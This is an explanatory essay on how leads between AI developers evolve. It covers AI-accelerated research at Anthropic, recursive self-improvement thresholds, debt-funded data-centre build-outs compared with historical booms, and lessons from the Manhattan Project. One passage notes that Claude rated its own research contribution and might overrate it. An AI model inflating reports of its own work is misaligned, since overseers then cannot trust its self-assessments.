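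A small model, which is not Kokotajlo's, shows why. Let G be the gap in doublings, p and q the doublings a year that the leader and the follower achieve by themselves, and λ the rate at which leaks close the gap. Then

dG/dt = p − q − λG

and the gap settles at (p − q)/λ. If p is 3, q is 2 and λ is 1, the gap is one doubling, or four months of the leader's progress. Now let AI quadruple both p and q. If leaks stay as slow as before, the gap grows to four doublings, a factor of 16, and the follower is still four months behind. If leaks also become four times as fast, the gap stays at one doubling and the lag shrinks to one month. The argument from lead time and pace therefore needs research to speed up more than copying does.

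### How much AI research AI systems do

As of late 2026, the most likely cause of such a speed-up is AI that helps with AI research. A developer uses its newest model to write training code, run experiments and analyse the results, so the next model arrives sooner. Followers don't get an equally good model until later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that this could turn fairly small differences in technical skill between developers into large gaps in capability.

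The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

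Anthropic used Claude to measure how much Claude contributes to the company's AI research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated Claude's level of contribution. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

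Claude's share of the work also differs from the gain in research speed. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it halved the time needed for 90% of the work, research would go 1.8 times as fast. Under what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the part of the work that doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. Human code review has become such a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the pace at which its models improved rose by far less.

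### How much faster Anthropic has become

In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version of the document put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

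METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives a newer estimate. Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and examining data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress is twice as fast, a four-month lead is worth a factor of 4 instead of 2.

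The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

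Measured lags leave out unreleased models, and Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no acceleration. The unreleased models may therefore be the part of the lead that matters most for research.

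The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is weaker than the evidence that it happened. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. One rival explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that these models improve two to three times as fast as others on three measures of capability, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted that AI had helped researchers enough to explain Mythos Preview. Anthropic surveyed 18 researchers, and only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

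Staff surveys are a poor guide to how fast a company is progressing. In October, employees who used the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity doesn't measure the pace of the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic counted a missing answer in an earlier survey as a negative one.

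Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. The benchmarks also favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, so progress in messier work may have been slower.

### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

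A one-off doubling of pace enlarges a lead once. If each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a larger improvement next time, the lead can keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and define it as acceleration that continues even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. It happens if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. Both roughly tripled each year in the data they use, so r is 1. The term c is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, and they put it at about 6.5 on Epoch AI's index. The term e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on that index, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

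To estimate e, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. That makes e equal to ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, and gives a total of 0.56. Because the total is below 1, AI still adds to progress, but the extra speed fades unless people or compute are also added. The true gain was very probably less than fourfold, and if it was twofold, e is about 4% per point.

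The result is sensitive to r, however. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and research effort still triples, r becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Research effort has probably grown faster than that, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect e to rise as models improve, because a point gained by a recent model helps research more than a point gained by GPT-2 did. When METR (2026) published a note on the paper in July, two of its authors wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

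*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" much like the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, above 1 when the process sustains itself. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, so METR's finding of a doubled pace doesn't settle whether the process sustains itself. The answer may not matter much to a follower, because even a temporary spurt gives the leader months to sign up customers and buy chips.

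### What could limit or close the gap

AI can multiply a company's researchers much more easily than the chips they need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its budget efficiently, 1% more of an input raises research output by 1% times that input's share of the budget. Researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models in 2024. If that share held constant, employees who were twelve times as productive would speed up research by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. This is close to METR's estimate, though the twelvefold figure is too uncertain for the match to mean much. The gain would be smaller if extra researchers were nearly useless without extra experiments, and attempts to measure this have been inconclusive. Scarce compute therefore slows the leader, but this does little to help followers, who usually have less of it.

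Diminishing returns would help followers more, because the leader reaches them first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples by collecting the low-hanging ones. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to The Decoder. People had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each further 1% improvement took them roughly 16 hours of work. Six AI models started from a highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000, and contributed little. More recent models may do better.

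AI may also be good at improving only some parts of training. If two stages each take half the compute and AI helps with just one of them, cutting that stage's compute to zero only doubles efficiency. Progress then stalls until something improves the other stage. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion.

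It is harder to judge whether leaks are speeding up along with research, and no one has published a measurement of this. AI agents can presumably help a company reproduce a rival's methods as well as invent new ones, but a leader can keep its best models and methods to itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by saying that the details might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic evidently believes that its methods are worth copying and that secrecy can delay the copying.

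Rivals are automating their research at about the same time, which makes it less likely that one company will pull away from all the others. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports that the major American developers have all begun to automate large parts of their research, and OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. With a lead of one month, even a fourfold pace gives only a small advantage. Followers nine months behind are in a much worse position, so automation could widen the gap between the frontier group and the companies behind it while the group's members stay close together.

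About 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. To keep up, a follower would have to pay for the chips to run that many agents and test their ideas, even if it had an open-weight model that could do research.

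## Who pays for the build-out, and what earlier private investment booms suggest

The companies that build data centres for AI pay for them with their own profits and, increasingly, borrowed money. Chip makers and cloud companies also invest in developers that buy from them. The leading developers can keep raising their budgets only as long as money keeps coming from these sources, other investors and their own customers.

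### Customers

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its annual run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. Epoch AI puts the run rate at $9 billion at the start of the year and $30 billion three months later, so growth has slowed since then. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

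OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

The two run rates add up to about $131 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, plan more than five times as much capital expenditure in 2026. The comparison is rough, since the companies' data centres do much besides serving the two leading developers and will earn money for years. But those developers' current revenue clearly cannot fund construction on this scale.

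The leaders also have little money left over. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it incurred an additional $5 billion in computing costs. It has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on compute with its infrastructure partners, eleven times its October run rate.

### From cash flow to debt

Until recently, the four big technology companies could easily pay for their data centres with cash from their operations. In the first nine months of 2025, they generated $401.7 billion in operating cash and spent $257.4 billion on capital expenditure. In the same period of 2026, they generated $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish article on their accounts. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their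 own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025.

Free cash flow is the cash left from operations after capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at three of the four companies, and Meta's was negative for the first time since it went public in 2012. These figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. The table adds the companies' own spending plans, collected in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and analysts' consensus forecasts for 2027, from *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German article about a report by the rating agency Fitch. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

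| Company | Capex, January–September 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capex, 2026 | Forecast capex, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 175.7 | −33.5 | 220 | 299 |
| Alphabet | 132.0 | −9.1 | 195–205 | 322 |
| Microsoft | 106.0 | 18.6 | 170 | 205 |
| Meta | 83.1 | −2.1 | 135–145 | 212 |
| Total | 496.7 | −26.1 | 720–740 | 1,038 |

Bank of America expects capital expenditure of up to $1,163 billion and negative cash flow of about $163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

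Bonds fill much of the gap. According to Fitch, the four companies and Oracle, which also builds data centres for AI, sold less than $50 billion of bonds a year up to 2024. The total rose to $108 billion in 2025 and to $277 billion by 11 November 2026. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* gives a larger total for the same five companies, $370.7 billion by 4 November.

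The US Federal Reserve uses a wider definition that covers all debt issued for data centres and other advanced computing. By October 2026 such debt had reached $680 billion, five times the figure for the whole of 2023 (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). This total leaves out some private placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

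Larger obligations don't appear as debt. A cloud company may, for example, sign a long lease on a data centre that another firm has yet to build. The builder borrows the money, and the lender agrees because the cloud company has promised to pay rent. The loan is in the builder's accounts, but the cloud company bears much of the risk. It can also guarantee the resale value of chips and pay the difference if they sell for less.

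In the second quarter of 2026, seven large technology companies had over $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments and almost $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun, compared with less than $1 trillion in ordinary debt. These figures come from the Fed's November report on financial stability, as cited in Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). These commitments have grown faster than debt (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). By the end of September, Alphabet alone had more than $1 trillion in purchase commitments, future leases and other obligations, according to United Daily News' *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

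The $3 trillion is a maximum, though. Fed governor Michael Barr also warned in a speech that companies usually state such obligations without discounting future payments, so they are not directly comparable with debt (summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*).

Lenders have started to charge more. The average extra yield on highly rated American technology bonds over government bonds rose from 0.76 percentage points at the end of 2025 to 1.08 in early November, according to Newmoney's *Νέος πυρετός δανεισμού από τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς για την AI* (2026). Meta paid 2.2 points over US government bonds on a 30-year bond that month, about 0.9 points more than on a similar bond in April. But these bonds still attract more buyers than the companies need, and Goldman Sachs expects them to fund about 35% of capex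 in 2027, roughly the same share as in 2026. Weaker borrowers have much more trouble, and Barr said the cost of capital had risen significantly for lower-rated companies that depend on outside money.

### Share sales and suppliers' money

Anthropic's stock-market listing shows how much money public investors will still provide. On 18 November 2026, the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78, for a total of $81.3 billion. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of the shares and Anthropic sold the rest, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar rights. The shares closed at about $97 on their first day.

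News reports called Anthropic's listing the largest ever, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. SpaceX's banks later exercised an option to sell more shares, bringing its total to $85.7 billion (Israel National News, *From record IPO to market surge*, 2026), so Anthropic's record applies only to the initial sales. SpaceX expects to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, so public investors are also backing developers that are not already in the lead.

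Alongside the listing, seven suppliers and cloud companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares at the same price. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. Some of this money fulfils earlier commitments, and the shares generally carry no voting rights.

Anthropic expects to receive $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees. If its compute spending keeps quadrupling each year from the late-2026 annual pace of nearly $40 billion, even the proceeds of a record share sale would cover only the next thirteen months of compute. Revenue will pay for part of that bill.

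In what economists call circular financing, suppliers invest in their own customers. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and has in effect paid $3 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. The deal is attractive if the developer succeeds, but if the developer fails, the chip maker loses the value of those shares and a major customer at the same time.

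Barr estimates that such investments in developers and young cloud companies total more than $100 billion. He says this is small for the investors but critical for the companies that receive it. It is also much less than the data centre builders' cash flow or borrowing, so circular deals cannot explain most of the boom. But suppliers influence which developers can keep competing by choosing whom to fund. Even Meta planned to sell $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

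### The funding limit

Once the leading developers have taken over most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling theirs only if the industry also quadruples the amount it installs each year. Better chips cover part of the increase, and capital spending has to cover the rest:

yearly growth in capex = growth in new compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar

Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so for compute to grow fourfold annually, capex would have to grow about 3.1-fold. In 2025, newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold while the large cloud companies' capex grew by 70%, which implies that compute per dollar rose faster, by about 60%. At that rate, capex would have to grow 2.5-fold each year. Epoch AI itself says only that capex would have to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

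| Yearly growth in capex | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $4 trillion | $8 trillion |
| 2.5x | $1 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $16 trillion |
| 3.1x | $1 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $9.6 trillion | $30 trillion |

For comparison, $8 trillion is about a quarter of current US GDP, and $30 trillion is nearly all of it.

The lowest of these paths, the doubling path, would cost $15 trillion from 2027 to 2030. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, each dollar invested must bring in about 26 cents a year after other costs, or about $4 trillion a year in total. If electricity, staff and other expenses take half of revenue, customers would have to pay roughly $8 trillion a year by early 2031.

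That is sixty times the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. Revenue would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year. Anthropic is growing faster than that now, but the growth would have to continue until revenue reached the trillions. The total changes with the assumptions but remains large. If half the money went into buildings and power equipment that lasted twenty years, customers would still have to pay about $5.7 trillion. Even if capex stayed at $1 trillion, yearly revenue would have to reach about $2.6 trillion after five years.

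Businesses could afford such sums only if AI greatly increased what they produce or replaced a large share of what they pay in wages. Epoch AI therefore thinks capex can keep growing this fast only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Forecasters expect much slower growth in capex. The consensus forecast is that the five companies' capex will rise 46%, from $772 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027. Fitch's forecast is lower, and it expects AI capex to peak in 2027. Oracle expects its own capex to fall in its 2029 financial year.

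AI progress would not necessarily stop, because developers with steady budgets could keep adding chips and improving their methods. But a sudden loss of confidence could cut the leaders' budgets much further than the forecasts suggest.

### American railways

The historian Liaquat Ahamed studied such a loss of confidence in his book on the American railway boom, *1873*, and compares the episode with AI in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026). Between 1865 and 1872 the US network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles. Stock markets were small, so companies raised more than three quarters of the money by selling bonds, many of them to Europeans. Unlike a missed dividend, which only disappointed shareholders, a missed interest payment could bankrupt a railway.

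Railway companies built competing lines along the same routes and extended others into thinly populated states with too little traffic to support them. By autumn 1872, barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends. The largest project was the Northern Pacific, which was to run from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. Jay Cooke, the most prominent banker in the United States, had promised to raise $100 million for it. War between France and Prussia had unsettled European investors, and by early 1873 he had raised only $14 million. He began lending the railway his own bank's money, although depositors could withdraw it at any time.

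On 18 September 1873, New York's largest banks refused to lend Cooke any more money, and his bank closed. The stock exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, a third of all railway bonds had stopped paying interest. The crash delayed the railway network's growth by about five years, but investors returned, and booms in the 1880s and 1890s also ended in crashes. An interview on Thompson's website attributes most of the period's economic crises to the railways, which also paid politicians for favours.

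The railway track outlasted the companies that had paid for it. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875, its bondholders exchanged their bonds for shares, and workers completed the line in 1883. After the crash of 1893, J. P. Morgan and other bankers combined many failed railways into larger systems. Investors who had lost money on the original bonds could still travel on the line, but they often had to pay whatever the new owner charged.

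Railway executives used discriminatory terms to limit access to their lines before Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railways. In 1906, Congress gave the commission the power to set maximum fares. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* compares the executives' limits on access with the way large technology companies have created scarcity in data and computing capacity, even though many customers can share both.

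### Electricity and telecoms

In electrification, by contrast, much of the consolidation came before the crash. In the 1920s holding companies bought up local power suppliers across the United States, often with borrowed money and through several layers of subsidiaries. When Samuel Insull's group, one of the biggest, collapsed in 1932, the power stations kept running and the holding companies' investors bore the losses. Congress then made the industry less concentrated through the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which forced many of the remaining groups to break up. Customers still bought electricity from local monopolies with regulated prices.

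In the late 1990s, new and established telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products, an early form of circular financing. Traffic grew quickly, but capacity grew faster, and prices collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002, WorldCom after a huge accounting fraud. Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened accounting rules.

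Fibre that had ruined its first owners then became cheap capacity for others. A Singapore company bought control of Global Crossing for $250 million, a small fraction of what the network had cost. Larger telecom companies later bought the networks. Verizon bought WorldCom's successor in 2006, and Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011. Internet companies that had laid no cable themselves built businesses on the cheap bandwidth. The crash concentrated ownership of the networks but made it easier to start a company that used them.

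### How large the AI boom is by comparison

Published estimates of these booms disagree, mainly because they count different things.

| Boom | Share of US GDP | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1870s and 1880s | 2.5% on average, nearly 5% at the peak | Railway construction (Ahamed) |
| Railways, 1870 | 6.0% | Railway spending in the peak year (Tunguz) |
| Telecoms, 2000 | 1.2% | Telecom and fibre investment (Slok) |
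| Information technology, 1995–2000 | nearly 5% at the peak | All IT investment (Ahamed) |
| AI, 2025 | 1.4% | Large cloud companies' capex (Slok) |
| AI, 2026 | about 3% | Worldwide AI capex at a yearly rate, divided by US GDP (Epoch AI) |
| AI, 2027–2029, forecast | about 3% a year | Large cloud companies' capex (Slok) |

The 6.0% figure for railways comes from a blog post by the investor Tunguz. The telecom figure comes from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026) by Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo. Ahamed's railway figures are probably more reliable because he worked from archives.

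Slok compares single years, and on his definition spending on AI passed the telecom peak in 2025 and will be more than twice as high in 2027. Barr instead compares cumulative capex and debt since 2020 with the cycle that began in 1995, and says that AI investment has not yet overtaken the telecom boom but may do so soon. Slok also finds that AI spending is growing much faster, by about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year between 2025 and 2027, against 0.15 for telecoms. He warns that AI spending could shrink just as quickly.

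### How far the comparison holds

AI chips lose value much faster than railway track or fibre. If hardware keeps 72% of its value each year, as the cost estimates for GPT-4 and similar models assumed, it retains about 37% after three years and 19% after five. A railway that stood idle for five years after 1873 was still useful when traffic recovered, and a company could connect newer equipment to old fibre. An AI data centre left idle for five years would still have its building and power connection, but most of its chips would be obsolete. A bust would therefore leave less for later owners, unless they could use the chips almost immediately.

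Some of the debt will last much longer than the chips. Fitch calculates that 61% of the big technology companies' borrowing in 2026 runs for more than seven years and 28% for more than twenty. Unlike the railways of the 1870s, Microsoft and Alphabet can repay their bonds with income from other businesses. A specialised data centre company may have to replace its chips several times before it repays the loan for its buildings.

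Ahamed notes that investors used to be reassured that the world's richest companies were paying for AI out of their profits. He thinks the move towards debt has made the boom more vulnerable. Each company may know that the industry is building too much, yet continue because the winners' rewards would be so large. In June he thought one of the original AI start-ups might run out of money. Anthropic has since raised over $100 billion, which makes that less likely in its case but is little evidence about weaker developers.

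So far there is no sign of unused capacity like the empty trains and unused cables of the earlier booms. Chip rents rose in early 2026, and Microsoft's capital spending fell short of its plan partly because suppliers delivered capacity late. But this shortage is weaker evidence of lasting demand than it seems, because developers pay some of their rent with investors' money. If investors withdrew, part of the demand would disappear while new data centres were still opening.

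A shortage of credit could also affect a developer with healthy sales. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers rely on outside financing and might delay, reduce or reprice the capacity they have promised if they can't get it. Moltzen (2026) explains in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* that the lenders include pension funds, insurers and banks. Losses could therefore spread well beyond technology companies.

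### Who would gain from a bust

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecom regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a railway-style bust unless regulators act first. The four big technology companies' finances lend this warning some support. Halving their planned capex for 2026 would free about $365 billion a year, three and a half times what Anthropic raised in November. They could use that money to buy struggling developers while other investors stayed away.

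The largest firms' guarantees could also bring them more of the hardware. In the Fed's view, close financial ties might allow these firms to absorb losses in a downturn and so protect the wider financial system. A company that has guaranteed a smaller firm's data-centre lease may end up paying for it, and would then have a strong reason to use the data centre itself. But the guarantees could also leave the company with much larger losses than its balance sheet suggests, and less money for acquisitions.

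Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also questions whether a bust would help newcomers. It argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are missing, whether infrastructure owners become profitable or consolidate after a crash. After the telecom bust, a new website needed only cheap bandwidth, but a new AI developer today would often have to rent chips from companies such as Google and Microsoft, which sell their own AI products and can decide how much capacity to offer competitors.

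The case for newcomers is strongest if lenders end up with the hardware. A bank or pension fund that takes over a data centre has no model to protect and loses money while the chips sit idle. It would presumably rent them to anyone who could pay, much as the new owners of bankrupt fibre networks did. Princeton CITP adds that open-weight models could also remain useful after a bust. They would still be available if their developer failed, and would cost less to run on cheap chips, though anyone left might not train a successor.

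Whether a bust helps a follower catch up depends on how it changes the ratio between the leader's budget and the follower's. Cheaper chips alone would not be enough, since the leader could buy them too. With the growth rates from the first example of the lag formula, a bust that halves the leader's budget but leaves the follower's unchanged shortens the lag by about four months. If the leader loses half its budget and the follower loses three quarters, the lag grows by the same amount.

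Followers with other profitable businesses, such as Meta, ByteDance and Tencent, are best placed to keep spending through a bust. Start-ups such as Moonshot would struggle, and so might OpenAI, despite being one of the leaders. Google's advertising income and in-house chips would give it an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. A bust could therefore change which companies lead without increasing their number.

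Wheeler's condition that regulators act first is hard to meet. The Interstate Commerce Commission was created fourteen years after the crash of 1873, when the railways were still running on much the same routes. If a regulator took that long to secure access for newcomers to AI, the owners would have replaced the surplus chips several times by then.

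## What state-run technology projects suggest

A government could pay for frontier AI if private investors stopped. It could also merge a country's leading developers into one project while investors were still willing to fund them separately, which would concentrate development more than any market has so far. Proposals of this kind usually cite two American precedents, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

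### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Both projects began as a president's response to a foreign threat. Franklin Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December, because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. John F. Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union sent the first human into space. Congress agreed to fund it.

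*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how long the American government took to commit to building the bomb. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned Roosevelt in August 1939, but for three years the work stayed with a badly run committee and cost only $15 million. A British report on how to build a bomb reached the committee's head, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The project found powerful supporters in Washington only after an Australian physicist flew over to ask why nobody had answered. In the next three years it spent $1.8 billion, over a hundred times as much as before.

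The Manhattan Project cost as much as nine days of the Second World War. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of US GDP, and the project employed a little over 125,000 people, or one in every 500 workers. Scientific work took only 8% of the money. Most of the rest went on factories, especially those that separated the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb from the common form.

The Manhattan Project kept its funding because hardly anyone in Congress knew about it. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions. In February 1944, congressional leaders agreed to essentially unlimited funding without knowing what the project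 was for.

NASA had to ask openly for Apollo's funding every year. The program's budget peaked in 1966 at $3 billion, also about 0.4% of GDP, and was already falling when the first astronauts landed in 1969. (The 0.8% figure often used in comparisons with AI covers all of NASA.) The last landing was in 1972.

The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the less successful energy research that the US government funded after the oil crisis of 1973. In 2008 dollars, this research cost $118 billion over 35 years, more than Apollo's $98 billion and far more than the Manhattan Project's $22 billion. The two earlier projects each had a single goal and a single customer, the government, whereas the energy research had several goals, some of them in conflict, and its inventions had to sell on the open market. A corporation set up to make synthetic fuels closed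 in 1986, after oil prices had fallen.

AI fits neither pattern neatly. A government might want it for defence, as governments wanted the atomic bomb, but most of its value would come from sales to companies and households. There is also no agreed test of whether an AI project has finished.

### How long the leads lasted

Nick Bostrom observes that the second country in a race for a strategic technology usually trailed by months or a few years. His observation is based on a table of dates in *Superintelligence*. The table below gives part of it. Ord reproduces the first three rows.

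| Technology | US | Soviet Union | UK | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 1971 | 1965 | 1970 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | – | – | 2003 |

Some of these dates depend on definitions. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. The Soviet Union also flew a long-range test missile in 1957, before the United States did, and Britain bought its missiles from the United States. Still, the second country was never more than four years behind the first, while the fifth could be decades behind and some countries never tried.

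Apollo's lead lasted much longer. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights. More than half a century later, no other country has landed people on the Moon, mostly because no other government wanted to pay for it.

The longest of the gaps between first and second, from the American bomb of July 1945 to the Soviet one of August 1949, is also the best documented. Soviet physicists had an official programme from 1939 and got some important things right by themselves. They realised that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, which the American programme overlooked for two years until the British pointed it out. But they assumed that a reactor's uranium had to be mixed evenly with the material that slows the neutrons, and so wrongly concluded that natural uranium would not work.

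Spies corrected this mistake in 1943 and reported the same year that reactors produce plutonium, which offers a cheaper route to a bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on detailed documents on the plutonium bomb's design. One Soviet estimate put the total material from spies at 10,000 typed pages. Historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet project one or two years, so without them the lag might have been five or six years.

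Knowing that a bomb was possible also helped. Before 1945, a government risked spending a fortune on a bomb programme and getting nothing. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, after learning that others were working on a bomb, and again straight after Hiroshima, which showed that one would work. American secrecy was itself a clue, because Soviet scientists noticed that leading physicists had stopped publishing in journals.

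The Soviet Union still had to get materials and build plants, which was slow. Uranium was so scarce that the stocks Soviet troops found in Germany brought the first large reactor forward by about a year. A follower that steals an AI model's weights gets the finished product, whereas the Soviet spies got only instructions. This is one reason to expect shorter lags in AI than in nuclear weapons. Ord thinks that even a developer as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within two months to two years. He concedes that the Soviet Union had an unusual advantage because many Western scientists and students sympathised with communism.

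The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted several years, but it did not lead to the world domination that Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and its leaders did not want to start another war to stop other countries from building their own.

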